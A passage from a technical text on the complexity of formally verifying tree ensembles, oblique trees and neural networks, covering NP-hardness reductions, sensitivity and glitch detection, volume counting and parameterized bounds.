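The counterexamples so far have been single inputs, but a counterexample to fairness is a pair of inputs, like the two loan applicants. Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*, call a classifier sensitive to a set of features if changing only those features can change its decision. For a single tree, a verifier can check this by comparing all pairs of leaves. For ensembles of trees of depth 3, deciding sensitivity is NP-hard even when the set contains only one feature.

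The proof adds a new variable V to a 3-SAT formula, together with a clause that is true only if V is true. The ensemble has one tree per clause, and the trees' values make its output positive exactly when all clauses are true. When V is false, the output is never positive, so changing V can change the decision only if some assignment makes all the original clauses true.

*Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* (Varshney, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) shows that sensitivity is NP-hard even for stumps, although the box query for one input is easy. The proof reduces from subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up to a target. Each number gets a 0/1 feature and a stump that contributes the number if the feature is 1. One more stump contributes −(target + ½) or −(target − ½), depending on the value of the feature under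 examination.

With the numbers 3, 5 and 8 and a target of 11, selecting 3 and 8 gives an output of −½ or +½, so the last feature decides the sign. With a target of 12, no selection works. The nearest totals are 11, for which both outputs are negative, and 13, for which both are positive. To answer the box query, the verifier only needs the largest possible sum, which it can find one feature at a time. Sensitivity requires the sum of the other features to fall within a narrow range, so the right setting for each feature depends on the rest.

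The problem can be solved in polynomial time for stumps if only a fixed number of features have to stay equal in the two inputs. A verifier can then try every combination of intervals for those features and compute the smallest and largest contribution of each other feature separately.

A sensitive pair may be a poor guide to how the model behaves in use. For one digit classifier, a solver returned two images that the model labelled 3 and 8, but both were meaningless blobs. Varshney and colleagues therefore look for pairs that resemble the training data. One method favours feature values that are common in the data, and another excludes boxes that contain no data points. Their tool can handle ensembles of up to 800 trees of depth 8.

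A glitch consists of three inputs that differ in a single feature, where the output rises and then falls, or falls and then rises, as that feature grows. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a university that rejects applicants with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65. The glitch's magnitude is the smaller of the two jumps in output divided by the distance between the outer inputs. In a model for diagnosing breast cancer, the predicted risk dropped and rose again within a tiny range of one measurement of cell shape, and three oncologists confirmed that this was an anomaly.

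For a single tree, a verifier could compare all triples of leaves in polynomial time. For ensembles, deciding whether a glitch above a given magnitude exists is NP-complete, even with trees of depth 4. The reduction builds two copies of a depth-3 tree for each clause, which outputs 1 if the clause is true and 0 otherwise. It then puts a test of a new feature r above each copy, so that the first copies are active when r ≤ −0.5 and the second when r > 0.5 − ε. In between, all trees output 0, so as r grows, the total goes from the number of true clauses to 0 and back.

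Suppose the formula has ten clauses and ε = 0.05. The outer inputs must be slightly more than 0.95 apart. If all ten clauses are true, the magnitude can reach almost 10/0.95, or about 10.5. With nine true clauses, it stays below 9.5. So a glitch of magnitude above 10 exists exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment.

Chandra and colleagues search for glitches with a mixed-integer program that contains three copies of the ensemble's variables. They found glitches in almost every model they examined. The search for the largest glitch finished within 5,000 seconds for 10 of 15 models, and model size was a poor predictor of running time. The search took less than seven minutes on an ensemble of 60 trees of depth 8 with 22 features, but ran out of time on another with 60 trees of depth 3 and the same number of features.

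### Counting sensitive regions

Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, count all the sensitive regions instead of looking for one sensitive pair. They divide the input space into cells at every threshold in the ensemble. A cell is sensitive if its output differs by more than a chosen margin from that of another cell with the same position in all non-sensitive features. The two cells can be at most a chosen number of thresholds apart.

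Counting is generally harder than finding one example, and here the number of cells can be exponential. Naik and colleagues represent the ensemble as a decision diagram whose branches can merge. For larger ensembles, they split the problem into parts and count each part separately. The parts can overlap, so adding the counts would include some cells twice. They correct for this with a sampling method, which gives a total within a chosen error of the true count with a chosen probability. On 3,194 problems with 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6, their approach was about ten times faster than general-purpose counting tools. They also found that ensembles trained with regularization, which discourages overly complex models, had fewer sensitive cells.

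The count treats narrow and wide cells alike, so the share of cells can differ a lot from the share of the input space they cover. The car's three stumps split distance at 20 and 70 metres and speed at 30 metres per second, which gives six cells. Changing only the speed can change the action only when the distance is between 20 and 70 metres. This range contains two of the six cells but covers half of all distances from 0 to 100 metres.

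## What changes when splits test several features at once?

An oblique split can represent a slanted boundary with a single test, while an ordinary tree has to approximate it in steps, using many leaves. Murthy, Kasif and Salzberg describe a program that learns oblique trees in *A System for Induction of Oblique Decision Trees*. They point out that an oblique tree may have fewer leaves than an ordinary tree and still contain more information, because each test is more complex. With d features, an oblique test stores d weights and a constant, while an ordinary test stores only the choice of feature and a threshold.

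Oblique trees are also harder to learn, though a tree that is hard to learn can still be easy to verify. A set of 100 training examples with ten features allows at most 1,000 different ordinary splits, but up to 1.8 × 10¹⁶ oblique ones. Finding the oblique split that misclassifies the fewest examples is NP-hard, so Murthy and colleagues combine a step-by-step search with random jumps to find good splits that may not be the best.

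### One linear program per leaf

In an oblique tree, the inputs that reach a leaf form a polytope, a region with flat sides that may be slanted. The verifier can check such a tree the same way it checks an ordinary tree with a slanted query region, by solving one linear program for each leaf with a forbidden action. Each program combines the inequalities on the path to its leaf with those of the query region.

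The small network for the car corresponds to an oblique tree with four leaves:

| Leaf | Conditions on the path | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ − 2x₂ ≤ 0 | brake |
| 2 | x₁ − 2x₂ > 0, x₂ ≤ 30 | accelerate |
| 3 | x₁ − 2x₂ > 0, x₂ > 30, x₁ − 5x₂ + 90 > 0 | accelerate |
| 4 | x₁ − 2x₂ > 0, x₂ > 30, x₁ − 5x₂ + 90 ≤ 0 | brake |

Suppose again that the car must not accelerate at a distance of 60 to 100 metres and a speed of 31 to 35 metres per second. Only leaves 2 and 3 accelerate, so two linear programs are enough to check this. Leaf 2 has no solution because it requires a speed of at most 30. Leaf 3 has the solution (100, 31), which is a counterexample. If the region ended at 64 metres, leaf 3 would have no solution, because at these speeds it requires a distance above 5 · 31 − 90 = 65 metres. Since neither program would then have a solution, this would prove that the car always brakes in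 the region.

In a tree with L leaves, each program has d variables and at most L − 1 inequalities from the path, plus those of the query region, so the total time is polynomial. For a single tree with real-valued features, oblique splits alone do not make verification NP-complete.

The reduction from 3-SAT to networks fails for these trees because it has to force every input to be 0 or 1. Each leaf covers a polytope, and a polytope that contains two assignments also contains the fractional points between them. The tree would therefore need a separate leaf for each assignment, whereas a network needs only two neurons per variable.

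### The nearest change of action

*Counterfactual Explanations for Oblique Decision Trees* (Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada, 2021) gives an exact algorithm for finding the smallest change to an input that would change a decision, such as the extra income an applicant would have needed to get a bank loan. This is the same problem as finding the distance to the nearest change of action. The algorithm finds the closest point in each leaf with the desired output, then picks the closest of these points.

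If the distance is the largest absolute change in any feature or the sum of the absolute changes, a linear program can find the closest point in a leaf. For the sum, the program adds a variable tⱼ for each feature j, requires tⱼ to be at least the absolute change in that feature, and minimises t₁ + … + t_d. For the Euclidean distance, the problem is a convex quadratic program, which is also solvable in polynomial time.

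At a distance of 50 metres and a speed of 30 metres per second, the car brakes because 50 − 2 · 30 = −10. The nearest point of leaf 3 is (60, 30), 10 metres away. Leaf 2 is closer, but its nearest point depends on how one measures the change:

| Measure | Nearest point of leaf 2 | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change | (53.3, 26.7) | 3.3 |
| Sum of changes | (50, 25) | 5 |
| Euclidean distance | (52, 26) | 4.5 |

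All three points lie on the line x₁ = 2x₂, and the car accelerates just beyond it. In a leaf box, a single point would be nearest under all three measures. With a slanted side, changing the distance affects how much the speed has to change, so the verifier must consider them together.

Within one leaf of an ordinary tree, the nearest point is the same for the sum of changes and the Euclidean distance, but the nearest leaf can differ. If one leaf requires changes of 3 and 3 and another requires 0 and 5, the second leaf is nearer by the sum (5 against 6) and the first is nearer by Euclidean distance (about 4.2 against 5). Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada also state that the overall nearest point is the same for both measures, which this example contradicts.

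In experiments on six datasets, the exact algorithm took between 2 and 810 milliseconds per input on average for oblique trees. For 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, it took 40 milliseconds for the Euclidean distance and about 580 for the sum. A simpler method, which looks for the nearest suitable example in the existing data, can miss every counterexample. When 47% of the pixels had to stay unchanged, it found none for any of the digits tested, while the exact algorithm found one for every digit.

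Deciding whether changing at most k features can change the action is easy for ordinary trees but NP-complete for oblique trees, even with real-valued features. The proof uses the exact cover problem, which is to choose sets from a list of three-element sets so that every element belongs to exactly one chosen set.

Each set becomes a feature that starts at 0. For each element, two opposite inequalities on the path require the features of the sets that contain it to add up to exactly 1. For example, if the elements are 1 to 6 and the sets are {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {4, 5, 6}, raising the features of {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} to 1 satisfies every test, so two changes are enough to reach the leaf. Each change affects only three sums, so with 3k elements, k changes can satisfy every test only if the k sets don't overlap. Linear programs don't help with the choice of features, because a limit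 on the number of changes isn't a linear inequality.

### The share of unsafe inputs

For an ordinary tree, a verifier can compute the exact share of violating inputs by multiplying side lengths, but polytopes have no such simple formula. Dyer and Frieze (1988), in *On the Complexity of Computing the Volume of a Polyhedron*, proved that computing a polytope's volume is as hard as computing the permanent of a matrix, a standard #P-hard problem. Gunluk (2026), in *Deterministic Volume Estimation of Truncated Hypercubes*, cites a stronger version of this theorem for a unit cube cut by a single inequality. Computing the exact share is therefore #P-hard even for a tree with one oblique split and two leaves.

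For positive weights a₁, …, a_d and a threshold b, the share of the unit cube with a₁x₁ + … + a_dx_d ≤ b is

1 / (d! · a₁ · … · a_d) · Σ (−1)^|S| · (b − a(S))ᵈ.

The sum runs over all sets S of features whose total weight a(S) is at most b, including the empty set. For 3x₁ + 5x₂ + 8x₃ ≤ 11, the qualifying totals are 0, 3, 5, 8, 3 + 5 and 3 + 8. The share is

(11³ − 8³ − 6³ − 3³ + 3³ + 0³) / (6 · 120) = 603/720,

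or about 84%. With 50 features, the sum can have up to 2⁵⁰ terms.

A better formula is unlikely to avoid this growth, because exact volumes can be used to count subsets. Suppose all the weights are whole numbers. While b moves from one whole number to the next, the sets in the sum stay the same, and the volume is a polynomial in b. Computing the volume at d + 1 values of b in this range determines the polynomial, and its leading coefficient gives the number of these sets with even size minus the number with odd size. Adding the same very large number to every weight separates the sets by size, so each size can be counted separately. A fast algorithm for exact volumes would therefore count the subsets with a total of at most b, which is #P-complete.

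Approximating the share is much easier. *Volume*, an entry in an online list of polytope problems at TU Darmstadt, describes a randomized algorithm by Dyer, Frieze and Kannan that comes within any chosen percentage of the true volume with probability at least 3/4. Its running time is polynomial in the input size and 1/error. Repeating it and taking the median makes a wrong result very unlikely. The regions of different leaves don't overlap, so a verifier can add their approximate volumes, and if each is accurate to within 1%, so is the total. According to the same entry, exact volumes can be computed in polynomial time when the number of features is fixed.

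Gunluk gives a deterministic approximation algorithm for a cube cut by a fixed number of inequalities with non-negative weights, and for some curved constraints. The square of the number of inequalities appears in the exponent of the running time, so the method is practical only for leaves at the end of short paths.

A developer may not need any of these algorithms to measure common violations. Testing 10,000 random inputs estimates a share of 84% with a typical error of 0.4 percentage points, regardless of the number of features. Random testing is much worse at finding a violation that affects one input in a billion. The linear programs can still determine whether any violation exists, so losing exact volumes only makes a violation's size harder to measure precisely.

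### Features that only take whole values

The linear programming argument depends on real-valued features, but many states also include discrete features, such as the current gear or whether an indicator is on. If all features must be 0 or 1, even testing whether any input can reach a single leaf may be NP-hard.

Consider a path with two tests:

3x₁ + 5x₂ + 8x₃ ≤ 11 and 3x₁ + 5x₂ + 8x₃ ≥ 11.

The car accelerates if both tests hold and brakes otherwise. With 0/1 features, it can accelerate only if some of the numbers 3, 5 and 8 add up to exactly 11. The input (1, 0, 1) works because 3 + 8 = 11. If 12 replaces 11 in both tests, no selection adds up to 12, so the car never accelerates. A linear program could still find the solution (1, 0.2, 1), since 3 + 1 + 8 = 12. This solution is a counterexample to the claim that the car never accelerates only if the features can take real values.

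Finding such a selection is the subset sum problem, so verifying an oblique tree with three leaves is NP-complete if the features are 0 or 1. NP-completeness requires at least two tests, because with only one, the verifier can set each feature to whichever value helps satisfy the test. In this tree, a value that helps satisfy one inequality makes the other harder to satisfy.

Like the knapsack problem, subset sum is only hard when the numbers are very large. On longer paths, even the weights −1, 0 and 1 are enough to make verification hard. Take the two-clause formula again:

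(X₁ or X₂ or X₃) and (not X₁ or X₂ or not X₃).

A path can test whether x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1 and then whether x₂ − x₁ − x₃ ≥ −1. A 0/1 input passes the first test exactly when it satisfies the clause x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃, and the second exactly when it satisfies ¬x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ ¬x₃. If a path tests every clause of a formula this way, with each failed test leading to a braking leaf and the end of the path to an accelerating one, the car can accelerate exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment. A formula with c clauses gives a tree with only c + 1 leaves. Linear programs can't determine whether a satisfying assignment exists because they allow fractional values, and setting every feature to ½ passes all the tests, whatever the formula.

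Approximate counting becomes hard too. An efficient algorithm can approximate how many 0/1 inputs satisfy one linear inequality, but Gunluk shows that none can do so for two opposite inequalities unless P = NP. The condition −b ≤ a₁x₁ + … + a_dx_d ≤ b holds when every feature is 0, and deciding whether it has any other solution is NP-hard. An algorithm that guaranteed a count within a factor of less than two could decide this, because it would distinguish one solution from two or more.

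Categorical variables such as a person's occupation cause similar problems. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada represent each category as a 0/1 feature and require exactly one per variable to be 1. In an ordinary tree, a verifier can try the categories of each variable separately, but an oblique test can combine several variables. Finding the smallest change that gives the desired output then requires a mixed-integer program, which is NP-hard to solve in general. Solving the linear program and rounding the result can fail, because the rounded input can end up in a leaf with the wrong output. But for census data with almost 100 of these 0/1 features, the exact algorithm took less than a second per input on average.

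### Which tests stay easy?

In *Explaining Multivariate Decision Trees*, Carbonnel, Cooper and colleagues (2026) classify which tests keep it easy to check whether the values of certain features guarantee a tree's output. This check is a verification query whose input region fixes those features and leaves the others free.

They connect this question to the constraint satisfaction problem, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of values satisfies every condition in a list. Each path in a tree gives such a list, so an algorithm that solves these lists in polynomial time can check the tree one leaf at a time. The algorithm must also handle conditions that fix a feature's value and, because every split has two branches, the opposite of each test. Conversely, any list of conditions can be turned into a chain of tests like the one for the formula above. An input reaches the end of the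 chain exactly when it satisfies the whole list, so checking a tree is at least as hard as deciding whether its tests can all be satisfied together.

The following table shows some of the results, each for a tree that uses only the kind of test listed and its opposites.

| Features | Tests | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Real numbers | any linear inequality | polynomial time |
| Whole numbers | xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ c or xᵢ − xⱼ ≤ c, also with signs reversed or one feature missing | polynomial time |
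| Finitely many ordered values | any logical combination of two threshold tests | polynomial time |
| True or false | any condition on two features, or "at least two of three" | polynomial time |
| True or false | parity of any number of features | polynomial time |
| True or false | the conditions on two features, together with "at least two of four" | NP-complete |

If the car's distance and speed are whole numbers, the tests in the second row include a one-second rule, x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0. They don't include the two-second rule, x₁ − 2x₂ ≤ 0, because of the weight 2.

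For true-or-false features, Carbonnel and colleagues prove exactly which finite collections of tests make the problem easy and which make it hard. There are four families of easy tests, and if P ≠ NP, the problem can be solved in polynomial time only if all the tests in the collection belong to the same family. One family consists of parity tests. Another contains formulas built in a certain nested way from rules such as "if A and B, then C", and a third contains the same formulas with true and false exchanged. The fourth contains all conditions on two features and a few on three or four.

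"At least two of A, B and C" belongs to this last family because it means the same as

(A or B) and (B or C) and (A or C).

Every clause has only two literals, and a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether such clauses can all be true together. The test "at least two of four" cannot be written as clauses of two literals, so adding it to the tests on two features makes the problem NP-complete.

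The parity family shows that more expressive tests don't always make verification harder. An ordinary tree needs more than a million leaves to compute the parity of 20 bits, while a tree with a parity test needs two. Several parity tests on one path form a system of linear equations in which 1 + 1 = 0, which Gaussian elimination solves efficiently. Verification is easy here because each feature has only two values. If features can take three or more values and the tests concern the parity of several threshold comparisons, verification can encode graph colouring, so it becomes NP-hard. The other three families remain easy to verify.

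Carbonnel and colleagues also examined whether tests on two features make better trees in practice. In one example, the trees decide whether to buy a car. An ordinary tree of depth 3 uses five tests, while a tree with two tests, each on a pair of features, is about 1% more accurate on average. This second tree rejects cars with fewer than three seats or low safety, and accepts the rest if the price or the maintenance cost is below "high".

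An experiment on 47 datasets compared ordinary trees of depth 7 with trees of depth 5 whose tests could combine two features. These depths were chosen so that explanations of a decision would be about the same length for both kinds of tree.

| Average over the datasets | Ordinary trees | Trees with tests on two features |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test data | 85.2% | 86.1% |
| Tree size | 52.4 | 17.3 |
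| Features in an explanation | 3.29 | 3.17 |

The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant on any of the datasets. The difference in size is large, but this is partly due to the design of the experiment, since a full tree of depth 5 has only about a quarter as many nodes as one of depth 7. The result is mainly evidence that the smaller trees lose no accuracy. But they are harder to learn. In the largest datasets, combining features in pairs increased the number of candidate tests from 1,276 to more than four million, and the learning program could rarely prove within its ten-minute limit that it had found the best tree. These tests combine thresholds with "and", "or" and "either but not both", so the experiment doesn't measure the benefit of weighted sums.

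### Several oblique trees or linear models

In an ensemble of ordinary trees, leaf boxes that overlap in pairs always share a common point, which allows a verifier to search for cliques in a graph. A single oblique split can destroy this property. Consider three conditions on the car's state:

- the gap is more than two seconds, x₁ − 2x₂ > 0,
- the speed is above 30 metres per second, x₂ > 30,
- the distance is below 50 metres, x₁ < 50.

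Each condition describes a half-plane, and any two can hold together. For example, (100, 40) satisfies the first two, (40, 10) the first and last, and (40, 35) the last two. But no state satisfies all three, because the first two together require a distance of more than 60 metres, which the last rules out.

Suppose three stumps each output 1 if their condition holds and 0 otherwise, and the car accelerates if the sum exceeds 2. If any two of the conditions can hold together but all three cannot, the car never accelerates. The three leaves with output 1 still form a clique with the sum 3, so a verifier that only checks pairs would report a false counterexample. It would not miss a real one, since regions with a common point also overlap in pairs. The verifier can remove the false alarms by solving a linear program for each clique that suggests a counterexample. In principle, it could also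 check larger groups. By Helly's theorem, polytopes in d dimensions have a common point if every d + 1 of them do, so triples are enough for two features, but groups of 21 may be necessary for 20.

Oblique splits also make sums of stumps harder to verify. A reduction from 3-SAT shows that the query over a box, which is fast for ordinary stumps, becomes NP-complete even for real-valued features. Each variable gets two ordinary stumps, one that outputs 1 if x ≤ 0 and one that outputs 1 if x ≥ 1. For x between 0 and 1, their sum is 1 at both ends and 0 everywhere else. Each clause gets an oblique stump that outputs 1 if the values of its literals add up to at least 1.

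With d variables and c clauses, the total can reach d + c exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment. The two-clause formula has three variables, so its target is 5. The input (1, 1, 0) reaches it, with 3 from the variables and 2 from the clauses. Setting all inputs to ½ satisfies both clause tests but gives a total of only 2. These stumps serve the same purpose as the neurons in the reduction to networks. An ensemble can apply all the tests at once, but a single oblique tree would need a separate leaf for every assignment to do the same.

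Bassan and colleagues show that, for 0/1 features, an ensemble of two linear models is already hard to analyse. Each model votes yes or no by comparing a weighted sum of the features with a threshold, and one yes vote out of two counts as a majority under their definition. Suppose one model votes yes if 3x₁ + 5x₂ + 8x₃ is at most 10, and the other votes yes if the same sum is at least 12. The ensemble outputs no only when the sum is exactly 11, so deciding whether it always outputs yes means solving a subset sum problem.

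Their results concern explanations of individual decisions. For two linear models, checking whether given feature values guarantee the output is coNP-complete, and deciding whether changing at most k features can alter it is NP-complete. Both problems take polynomial time for any fixed number of ordinary trees. Finding the smallest set of features that guarantees the output takes polynomial time for one linear model but is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for five.

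With real-valued features, checking whether given values guarantee the output of K voting linear models takes polynomial time when K is fixed. A linear program can test whether each combination of votes is possible, and there are 2ᴷ combinations, or four for two models. Bassan and colleagues say in an appendix that their results for linear models extend to continuous inputs, but for this question that would imply P = NP.

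## Which restrictions make ensembles and networks tractable again?

The hardness proofs for ensembles and networks mostly use one feature per logical variable, so the number of features grows with the formula. Real controllers often use far fewer features, such as two in MountainCar and four in CartPole. When the number of features d is small, a verifier can check the regions of the input space one by one. A designer can also restrict the model, for instance by keeping the thresholds of different trees apart.

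### A single feature

With one feature, a verifier can check a tree ensemble by sorting its thresholds. An ensemble of 100 trees with 32 leaves each has at most 3,100 thresholds, which divide the line into at most 3,101 intervals. The verifier moves from left to right and updates the sum of the trees' outputs at each threshold. The depth of the trees doesn't matter, because every threshold appears in the ensemble's description.

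A network with one input and one hidden layer of n neurons is just as easy, since each neuron switches at a single point and the output has at most n + 1 linear pieces. Each further layer can multiply the number of pieces. Bournez and colleagues used narrow networks to show that verification is NP-hard even with one input if the number of layers is unlimited. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* gives a similar proof, which encodes the positions of k chosen variables as digits of a single number and uses one layer to extract each digit. With d inputs, the digits can be divided among the inputs, so about k/d layers are enough. Inputs and layers can therefore replace each other. This fits the running time of the simple algorithm that lists all regions, which is n^((ℓ−1)d) times a polynomial, because the exponent contains the product of the two.

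### Why the dimension stays in the exponent

The same paper shows that verification is W[1]-hard in d even with one hidden layer, so d probably can't be removed from the exponent.

The proof is a reduction from Multicoloured Clique, which is W[1]-hard in k. Given a graph whose vertices have k colours, the problem is to choose one vertex of each colour so that an edge joins every two chosen vertices. The network has one input per colour, so it has k inputs however large the graph is.

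Each vertex has a number, and an input selects a vertex by equaling its number. Three neurons per vertex create a narrow spike of height 1 at that number. Edges are harder to check because a neuron in the first layer receives only a weighted sum of the inputs, not the two values separately. So the proof uses numbers whose pairwise sums all differ, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. If the red vertices are 1 and 2 and the blue ones are 4 and 8, a sum of 6 can only come from 2 and 4. With the numbers 1 to 4, a sum of 5 could come from 1 and 4 or from 2 and 3.

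Three more neurons per edge create a spike wherever the two inputs add up to the edge's sum. The network outputs the total of all the spikes, which reaches k + k(k − 1)/2 if the graph has a suitable set of vertices and otherwise stays at least 1 lower.

Deeper networks are harder still. Verifying a network with ℓ layers is W[ℓ−1]-hard in d. Each of the classes W[1], W[2], W[3] and so on contains the one before, and most theorists believe that each is strictly larger. With more than one hidden layer, the inputs can give the positions of the true variables, and the later layers can evaluate a formula that alternates between "and" and "or", with one more alternation for each additional layer.

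Verifying tree ensembles is also W[1]-hard in the number of features. This follows from a geometric result in *Parameterized Hardness of Mixed 2-Sided Orthant Depth* (Döring and Tennigkeit, 2026). The geometric problem is to find a point that lies in as many regions as possible, where each region has an upper bound on one feature and a lower bound on another. A tree with two tests can output 1 inside such a region and 0 elsewhere, so a sum of these trees counts the regions that contain the input. Deciding whether the sum can exceed a given number is therefore the same as deciding whether some point lies in more than that number of regions.

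Their proof uses the same graph problem, with two features x and y per colour. The vertex with number s corresponds to x = s and y = −s. For every number a from 1 to the number of vertices of that colour, there are two regions:

- x ≥ a and y ≤ −a,
- x ≤ a and y ≥ −a.

With three vertices per colour, this gives six regions. The point x = 2, y = −2 lies in four of them, while a point that doesn't encode a vertex, such as x = 2, y = −3, lies in at most three. The proof includes enough copies of these regions that a point lying in the most regions must encode a vertex for every colour. Each edge adds four more regions. A point that selects both of the edge's vertices lies in two of them, and any other point that encodes a vertex for every colour lies in one. A point can therefore reach the target only if every two vertices it selects are joined by an edge.

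If each region has only one bound, the trees are stumps, and the verifier can maximise the sum one feature at a time, however many features there are. The problem therefore goes from easy to hard between depth 1 and depth 2, which is also where NP-completeness begins.

### How large must the exponent be?

W[1]-hardness doesn't determine how quickly the exponent must grow, so researchers usually turn to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that no algorithm can solve 3-SAT with v variables in 2^(o(v)) time. Here o(v) stands for any function that grows more slowly than v, such as √v. If the hypothesis is true, the exponent for verifying a network with a fixed number of layers must grow in proportion to d, and listing all regions is close to optimal.

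This again follows from a reduction, because a verifier with a much smaller exponent would give a faster algorithm for 3-SAT than the Exponential Time Hypothesis allows. W[1]-hardness constrains the exponent less but needs only the weaker assumption that W[1]-hard problems have no algorithm whose exponent is independent of the parameter. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implies this assumption, but the converse is not known.

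The hypothesis doesn't rule out an algorithm with a smaller constant in the exponent, and *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* leaves open whether n^(cd) steps are enough for some c below 1. A comparable saving is known for tree ensembles. Each leaf of an ensemble is a box with a weight, and the ensemble's largest output is the largest total weight of the boxes containing any one point. If a tree has leaves with negative weights, adding a large enough constant to all its leaves makes them positive and raises the total equally everywhere.

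*Combinatorial Designs Meet Hypercliques* (Gorbachev and Künnemann, 2023) explains that, given N boxes in d dimensions, an algorithm can find the point covered by the most boxes in about N^(d/2) steps. The exponent is the same when the boxes have weights. The methods are closely related to those for computing the volume of a union of boxes. *Klee's Measure Problem Made Easy* (Chan) gives a simple algorithm for that problem that takes O(N^(d/2)) time when d is at least 3.

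Cutting the space at every threshold produces more pieces than necessary. If at most one side of each leaf box passes through a piece, the ensemble behaves like a sum of stumps there, and its maximum is easy to find.

The exponent d/2 may be the best possible for ensembles. Any weighted box can be a leaf of a small tree whose other leaves are 0, so a much faster verifier would also solve the box problem faster. Gorbachev and Künnemann cite a proof that such a speedup would contradict a hypothesis about finding cliques of a given weight. For unweighted boxes, they prove that the exponent must be at least 1.90 for d = 4 and 2.22 for d = 5, assuming that a related problem about cliques in hypergraphs has no faster algorithm. The known algorithms have exponents of 2 and 2.5.

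### What the bounds amount to

The table compares a tree with 1,000 leaves, an ensemble of 100 trees with 32 leaves each, and a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The figures for N^(d/2) ignore constant and logarithmic factors.

| Model and bound | d = 2 | d = 4 | d = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree: leaf boxes | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Ensemble: (2KL)ᵈ | 4.1 × 10⁷ | 1.7 × 10¹⁵ | 2.8 × 10³⁰ |
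| Ensemble: cells between thresholds | 2.4 × 10⁶ | 3.6 × 10¹¹ | 5.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Ensemble: N^(d/2) with N = 3,200 leaves | 3,200 | 1.0 × 10⁷ | 1.0 × 10¹⁴ |
| Network: n^((ℓ−1)d) | 1.7 × 10⁷ | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 7.9 × 10²⁸ |
| Network: regions, counted more exactly | 4.3 × 10⁶ | 4.6 × 10¹¹ | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ |

The ensemble has at most 776⁴ cells, which occurs when its 3,100 tests are split equally among four features, giving each feature 776 intervals. In the network, 64 planes cut a four-dimensional space into at most 679,121 regions, and the second layer can cut each of these into up to 679,121 smaller regions.

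For four features (d = 4), the more exact count is thousands of times smaller than the general bound for the ensemble and about 600 times smaller for the network. The general bounds can therefore predict running time poorly. They also don't show which model is harder to check, since the network has the lower general bound but the ensemble has slightly fewer pieces in the more exact count and a much faster algorithm.

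Each region of the network also takes more work to check than a cell of the ensemble. Checking a four-dimensional box takes four interval comparisons, while checking a region of this network requires a linear program with up to 128 inequalities from the neurons alone. At ten million cells per second, the single tree would take a tenth of a millisecond and the ensemble's 3.6 × 10¹¹ cells would take ten hours. At 10,000 linear programs per second, the network's 4.6 × 10¹¹ regions would take about a year and a half.

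The bounds are more useful for showing how the work grows. With four features, doubling the number of leaves in the tree doubles the number of checks. Doubling the number of trees multiplies (2KL)ᵈ by 16 and N^(d/2) by 4. Doubling the width of the network multiplies the network's bound by 256. But these are worst-case figures, and a solver may rule out millions of regions at once by showing that the output can't reach the forbidden range in any of them.

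### Networks that list their linear functions

Verifying a network with one hidden layer is practical when it has few input features. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2020) gives an algorithm that visits each region into which the neurons' hyperplanes divide the input space and solves linear programs there. For n neurons and d features, its running time grows like n^(d+2)/d! multiplied by the time to solve a linear program. A network with 64 neurons and four features has at most 679,121 regions.

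They prove a similar result for two-level lattice networks, which can have many layers but a special structure. Such a network first computes a list of linear functions. It then takes the minimum within each of several groups of these functions, and finally the maximum of the group minima. The small network for the car can be written in this form:

f(x) = max( min(0, 90 − 3x₂), min(x₁ − 2x₂, x₁ − 5x₂ + 90) ).

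At (100, 31), the first minimum is −3 and the second is 35, so the output is 35, as before.

To verify such a network, the algorithm divides the space wherever two of the linear functions are equal. Within each region, the order of the functions is fixed, so the same function determines the output throughout and the verifier can use linear programs. The car's four functions form six pairs, but some pairs are equal along the same line, so there are only four distinct lines. With 64 functions and four features, there could be 2,016 hyperplanes and about 7 × 10¹¹ regions. The running time is polynomial in the number of functions, but the number of features is again in the exponent.

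Any ReLU network, including one that encodes a 3-SAT formula, can be written as a two-level lattice network. This doesn't contradict NP-completeness, because the formula's variables become features, so d is no longer fixed. The conversion can also make the network much larger. Ten copies of the zigzag function from the section on ReLU networks have 20 neurons in total, but their output has 1,024 different linear pieces, and the lattice network needs a separate function for each.

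Ferlez and Shoukry point out that their results relate verification time to a network's size, not to what it can express. The lattice form is easier to check partly because it already lists its linear functions, much as a tree lists its leaf boxes. Unlike an ordinary tree, it can use the same function in many separate regions while storing it only once.

### Keeping thresholds apart

Low dimension doesn't help with images or spam filters, which have hundreds of features. Calzavara and colleagues instead restrict the ensemble. When each feature may change by at most ε, they call an ensemble large-spread if any two thresholds for the same feature in different trees are more than 2ε apart. Thresholds within one tree can be arbitrarily close.

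Without this condition, checking the trees separately can give the wrong answer. Suppose three trees vote, and two of them test the same feature, with thresholds at 10 and 12. The feature's value is 11 and may change by up to 2. Lowering it below 10 flips the first tree's vote, and raising it above 12 flips the second's, but no single change does both. If the third tree can't be flipped, the majority vote can't change. A verifier that counted how many trees can be flipped individually would find two out of three and report a false counterexample.

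If the thresholds were 12 and 17, they would be 5 apart, which is more than 2ε = 4. No value would then be within 2 of both thresholds, so a change of at most 2 could cross only one of them. In a large-spread ensemble, changing a feature can therefore affect at most one tree. Changes that flip different trees involve different features, so the verifier can combine them without one undoing another.

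For a majority vote with an odd number of trees K, the algorithm has three steps:

1. For each tree that votes correctly, find the smallest change that flips its vote, using the linear-time method for a single tree.
2. If too few trees can be flipped to change the majority, report that the decision is safe.
3. Otherwise, sort the trees by the size of the change they need, combine the smallest changes that are enough to flip the majority, and compare the total with the limit.

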